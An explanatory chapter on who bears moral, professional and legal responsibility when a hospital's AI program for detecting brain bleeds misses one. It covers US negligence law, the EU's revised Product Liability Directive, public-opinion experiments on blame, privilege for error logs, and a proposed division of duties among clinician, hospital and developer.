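Suppose the hospital in the head scan example gives nobody time to read clinicians' reports of errors. Over five months, its radiologists report nine thin bleeds along the tentorium that the program missed. Each radiologist gets an automatic receipt, but nobody compares the reports or sends them to the manufacturer. Then a 74-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner comes in at night after a fall. The program does not flag her scan, a resident reports it as clear, and she goes home and keeps taking the blood thinner. Two days later she returns with a large bleed and permanent brain damage. A second look at her first scan shows a thin bright band along the tentorium.

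Who deserves blame, who failed in a professional duty and who has to pay are separate questions. Moral responsibility depends on what people knew and what they could have done. Professional duty is what a licensing board or employer expects. A radiologist who approves scans without opening them breaches it even if every patient is healthy. Legal liability determines who compensates the patient, and under some laws a company has to pay even if nobody there was careless.

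### What each of them owed the patient

The resident owed the woman a competent reading of the whole scan, whatever the program showed. Competent radiologists miss some thin bleeds, so that duty did not require a perfect reading. Nobody had told the resident that the program often missed bleeds in that spot. The radiologists who filed the nine reports had done what the hospital asked, and each may have known of only one or two misses.

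Only the hospital could see all nine reports together. It owed its staff a prompt check and, in the meantime, a warning to look at the tentorium whenever the program flagged nothing. That warning would have taken only one email, so the hospital bears most of the moral responsibility.

The developer owed its customers an honest account of what the program misses and a working way to report faults. It never received these nine reports. It would be much more to blame if other hospitals had sent it similar ones, or if it had found the weakness in its own tests and kept quiet.

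The answer changes with what the resident did:

| What happened | Clinician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepted a wrong output | Responsible if she relied on it instead of examining the scan | Responsible for not telling her about a known fault | Responsible if it knew of the fault or should have found it |
| She never saw the output | Judged on her own reading alone | Responsible if its set-up hid the output or left the scan waiting too long | Responsible if the software failed to deliver the output |
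| She overrode a correct output | Responsible unless she looked again and had a good reason | Responsible if it had ignored complaints about false alarms | Usually not responsible, unless false alarms had made the flags useless |

In the last row, the nine reported misses are irrelevant because the program found the bleed this time. But if the nine reports had been about false alarms, the hospital would share responsibility because it had let its staff learn to distrust the flags.

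### Should the clinician answer for the final decision?

The argument for holding the clinician responsible is that she is the last person who can prevent the harm. She has the training to judge the case and can reject the software's output. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to check it, and the patient might find that nobody accepts responsibility. An opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review proposes requiring a clinician to make every final decision on diagnosis and treatment, but it also assigns duties to hospitals and developers.

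Many junior doctors seem to accept that clinicians are responsible for errors involving AI. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% said the clinician alone is responsible when AI contributes to harm, and none said the developer alone is. Including those who said responsibility is shared, 86% held the clinician responsible and 41% the hospital or health district. Patients spread responsibility more widely. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76% would hold the hospital accountable for a misdiagnosis, 70% the radiologist and 55% the developer.

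The objection to blaming the person who reviews an algorithm's output is that they may have lacked the time, information or authority to catch the error. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, points out that designers and regulators tend to imagine this "human in the loop" as a well-trained physician with enough time. In practice, the reviewer may be rushed, tired of computer work or new to the task.

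The people involved may disagree about the clinician's role. A health system may want her to raise average accuracy, while the patient expects her to put that patient's interests first. Physicians may want to keep control partly because it protects their jobs and prestige. Price warns that such conflicts can go unnoticed unless someone designs the role carefully.

He adds that AI may be most valuable where experts are scarce. If so, a rule of always blaming the clinician would fall hardest on those least able to detect the model's errors, such as a clinical officer in Nairobi with no specialist to call.

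Much of the dispute is about whether more blame would make clinicians catch more errors. It might make them open every scan. But clinicians also miss model errors when they are looking for them, and blame does not give them more time or better information. A fairer rule is to judge a clinician by what a competent colleague would have done with the same time and information, and to hold the hospital responsible for how much of each it provided.

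Gitau considers the division of responsibility unresolved, both philosophically and legally. According to the Becker's piece, a World Health Organization survey released in November 2025 found that only four countries in its European region had liability standards for AI errors in health care.

### Negligence in the United States

An American patient who sues a clinician normally has to prove that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and caused the injury as a result. If a resident misses a bleed that she could have seen with ordinary care, it is a weak defence that the AI program also missed it. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so it is unclear how far a reasonable radiologist may rely on such a program.

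A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and, in many states, can also be liable for its own, which lawyers call corporate negligence. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court listed hospitals' duties, including maintaining safe equipment and enforcing adequate safety policies. The patient must show that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem, and the nine reports would be strong evidence that it did.

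She must also show that acting on the reports would probably have prevented her injury. Suppose residents find 50 of 100 such bleeds without a warning and 70 with one. The hospital's failure to warn them causes 20 of the 50 misses. For each of those 50 patients, the chance that a warning would have helped is 40%, which doesn't meet the "more likely than not" standard. All 50 could lose their cases against the hospital, although it harmed 20 of them. Some states avoid this result by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

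Suing the software maker is harder, for several reasons:

- Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies to products, and American courts have often doubted that software is one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a program estimating defendants' risk of reoffending was not a product under New Jersey law. Other judges have since let product claims over the design of apps go ahead.
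- A device maker can often meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician, and may argue that her decision, not its software, caused the harm.
- In many states the patient has to show that a safer design was feasible, which requires experts and access to the maker's test data.
- Federal law blocks most state claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices went through a lighter process, so this obstacle affects fewer of them.

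The contract may also require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses. The patient can still sue the vendor, but the hospital may end up paying.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including AI and cloud software. A patient who claims that software injured her has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

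One missed bleed would not prove a defect, because the test is the safety the public is entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a program to find every bleed. But for products meant to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms, courts should consider whether the product failed to do its job. That reasoning seems to apply to a program that alerts radiologists to bleeding. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing thin bleeds among the program's limitations in the manual. Foreseeable use also includes lapses of concentration, so a court might expect the design to allow for a tired radiologist.

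The directive also makes proof easier. If the patient shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to compile new documents from its data. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused her harm.

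Manufacturers remain responsible for as long as they can supply updates. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), they cannot defend themselves by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused it. But releasing a better version does not by itself show that the old one was defective, so manufacturers have one less reason to hold back a correction.

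A manufacturer is also liable for harmful behaviour that its product learns after the sale. If continued learning or an update substantially changes the product, EU law treats it as a new product from that date and the usual ten-year limit on claims starts again, as Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

A hospital that substantially modifies a program without the manufacturer's involvement can become liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid this liability by proving that the harm came from a part it had not changed. This would be hard to prove after fine-tuning, which can alter weights throughout a model.

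The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous law. However, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new rules. A manufacturer might therefore hesitate to make a major improvement to an old program.

Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and many were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). As of 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson, and Austria's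 government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Where a country is late, patients generally have to rely on its existing law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several other countries are keeping a defence for manufacturers when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland's draft does not allow it. Manufacturers of complex models may want to use this defence, but it would be hard to sustain once hospitals had reported the fault.

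The directive does not make a hospital liable just for using a defective program. The woman's claim that the hospital ignored nine reports would fall under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split.

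Italy has acted on its own. Since 30 September 2026, people harmed by AI there can obtain evidence, rely on a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and sue the liability insurer directly, according to *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* (Mondaq). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product.

### Experiments on blame

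In a 2026 paper, Choi, Kim and colleagues report two studies of how the public reacts when a hospital harms a patient. According to the University of Cambridge, participants in the first study were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action if AI was involved than if only a physician was.

The second varied how much the physician did. AI either did the main task under light supervision, produced an output that the physician then reviewed, or contributed to an assessment that the physician made independently. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports that participants held the hospital least responsible in the last case, and suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaboration. That would mislead patients if the physician had only ten seconds to approve each output.

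In a 2025 study, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One of the two invented cases was a missed brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
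| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Aidoc's program in Stockholm was wrong in 17 of its 3,704 negative results, or about 0.5%. A hospital that audits its AI can give a court a figure like this, so the audit records can also help a clinician defend herself.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up study in which 282 participants judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she had also read it before seeing the flag. If the two groups were equal in size, the real difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points. Having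 clinicians read scans before seeing the AI's result might therefore also reduce their legal risk.

Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because it can count against them if they disagree and are wrong. In Geneva, a radiologist who was afraid to reject any flag would have reported a bleed or ordered further tests for each of the 101 patients with a false alarm, and the hospital would have had no rejected flags to learn from.

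These experiments show how people react to a short written case, but they don't predict verdicts. The participants did not deliberate as a jury, hear opposing experts or see an injured patient. Saying that one would sue is also much easier than suing, and most real claims settle before trial. The published accounts do not describe a version in which the hospital had ignored earlier reports of the same error, so they don't show how a jury would divide blame between the resident and the hospital.

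### When the correction log becomes evidence

The hospital could have learned from the nine reports where the program fails, but a lawyer could also use them in court to prove that the hospital knew about the failures. A lawyer who obtains the log could look for every similar miss and ask what the hospital did about each.

American law protects some of these records. Almost every state has a peer-review law that keeps at least some of a hospital committee's discussions about the quality of care out of malpractice cases. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects such material from many providers to help them learn from it.

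Both protections have gaps. The federal act does not cover the patient's chart, the scan or other original records, and copying them into a protected file does not change that. It also generally does not cover reports the hospital must make to a regulator. Federal courts often refuse to apply state peer-review privileges to claims under federal law. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of adverse medical incidents, and in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017) the state's supreme court held that the federal act did not override that right.

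Whether a court would see the nine reports depends on why and how the hospital collected them. Flags that the software stores during routine operation are harder to protect from disclosure than an analysis written for a patient safety organisation.

Federal rules allow a hospital to share protected material with the manufacturer when a safety problem involves an FDA-regulated product. This exception does not cover decision support that is exempt from FDA regulation. For that software, the hospital would need another exception or would have to send only unprotected facts.

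Protection can also hurt the people it is meant to help. A radiologist who missed a bleed after twice reporting the fault might want to show the court her reports, but if they are privileged, she may need the hospital's agreement to use them. A sensible compromise is to keep the facts, such as the program's version, its output and the clinician's action, in an ordinary log and the committee's analysis in a protected file. The hospital would then remain answerable for reports it ignored, and its staff could still discuss their mistakes candidly.

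In the EU, legal protection for records varies by country, and the new disclosure rules may expose more of them. According to A&O Shearman, the German law lets a court order third parties to hand over evidence in a suit against a manufacturer. That evidence could include a hospital's correction log, although third parties can refuse on grounds such as professional secrecy or trade secrets.

A hospital might avoid recording errors because the records could help injured patients win compensation. Suppose that without a log, a fault injures ten patients a year and two of them win compensation. If the hospital keeps a log but ignores it, the extra evidence might raise that to four. If it acts on the log and reduces injuries to three, it pays an average of 1.2 claims a year, even with the doubled success rate. In this invented example, keeping a log saves the hospital money only if acting on it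 prevents more than half of the injuries. Pleading ignorance is also risky, because a court may decide that the hospital should have been monitoring the program.

### What to tell the patient

The law on privileged records does not stop a hospital from telling the woman the facts. The hospital should explain that the first scan showed a bleed, that the resident and the program both missed it, that the program had missed similar bleeds before, and what the hospital is changing. US rules on disclosure vary. Pennsylvania, for example, requires hospitals to disclose serious events in writing within seven days. In many states, expressions of sympathy cannot be used as evidence in court but admissions of fault often can, so hospitals may tell staff to say very little.

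Failing to talk with patients about an error can harm them further. *The struggle against perceived negligence* describes interviews with patients injured in Norwegian hospitals. Few received an apology or a detailed explanation, and none met the staff involved to clarify what had happened. Two patients received both an apology and an explanation, but found them noncommittal because nobody invited them to share their own experience. In *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, patients also asked to be able to dispute and correct an AI's conclusions. The woman's family should therefore be able to ask for a review and add their own account to it.

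### A possible division of duties

Each duty could go to whoever is best placed to carry it out:

1. Before the program goes into use, the developer states which cases it tends to miss. The hospital passes this on to clinicians and gives them enough time to examine each case themselves.
2. The clinician examines the case, flags outputs that she knows are wrong, and gives a brief reason when she overrides one.
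3. The program's owner in the hospital reads the flags together, has the serious ones checked and answers the clinicians who sent them.
4. If the error could harm someone, the hospital warns its staff, restricts the program or switches it off, and tells the developer.
5. The developer investigates, warns other customers, and either corrects the fault or explains how to work around it.
6. If a patient is harmed, the hospital preserves the records and tells her what happened. Where someone was at fault or the program was defective, it compensates her first and then recovers the developer's share.

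In the woman's case, the hospital failed at the third step. The resident would still answer for her own reading if a careful colleague would have seen the bleed.

Dividing responsibility could give everyone someone else to blame. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a Welsh survey, some respondents feared that clinicians would blame AI for their own mistakes. The clinician's duty to examine the case limits this shifting of blame, as do records of who knew what and when.

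Hospitals may object more strongly to paying first, because they bear the whole cost if the developer goes bankrupt or the contract excludes its liability. Small hospitals might then avoid programs that would have helped their patients. They could require vendors to carry insurance, but some lack the bargaining power. Having the hospital pay first is still easier for an injured patient, who would otherwise have to work out whether the software, the resident or the missing warning caused her injury.

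Developers could reply that many flags are mistaken and that they cannot investigate them all. The hospital should therefore confirm corrections before sending them when it can, but if the suspected fault is dangerous, it should report it without waiting for confirmation.

The plan could also move the unfairness from the resident to the program's owner. If she has half a day a week to read 200 flags, she may miss the pattern just as a rushed resident misses a bleed. The manager who set her hours should then answer for the failure.
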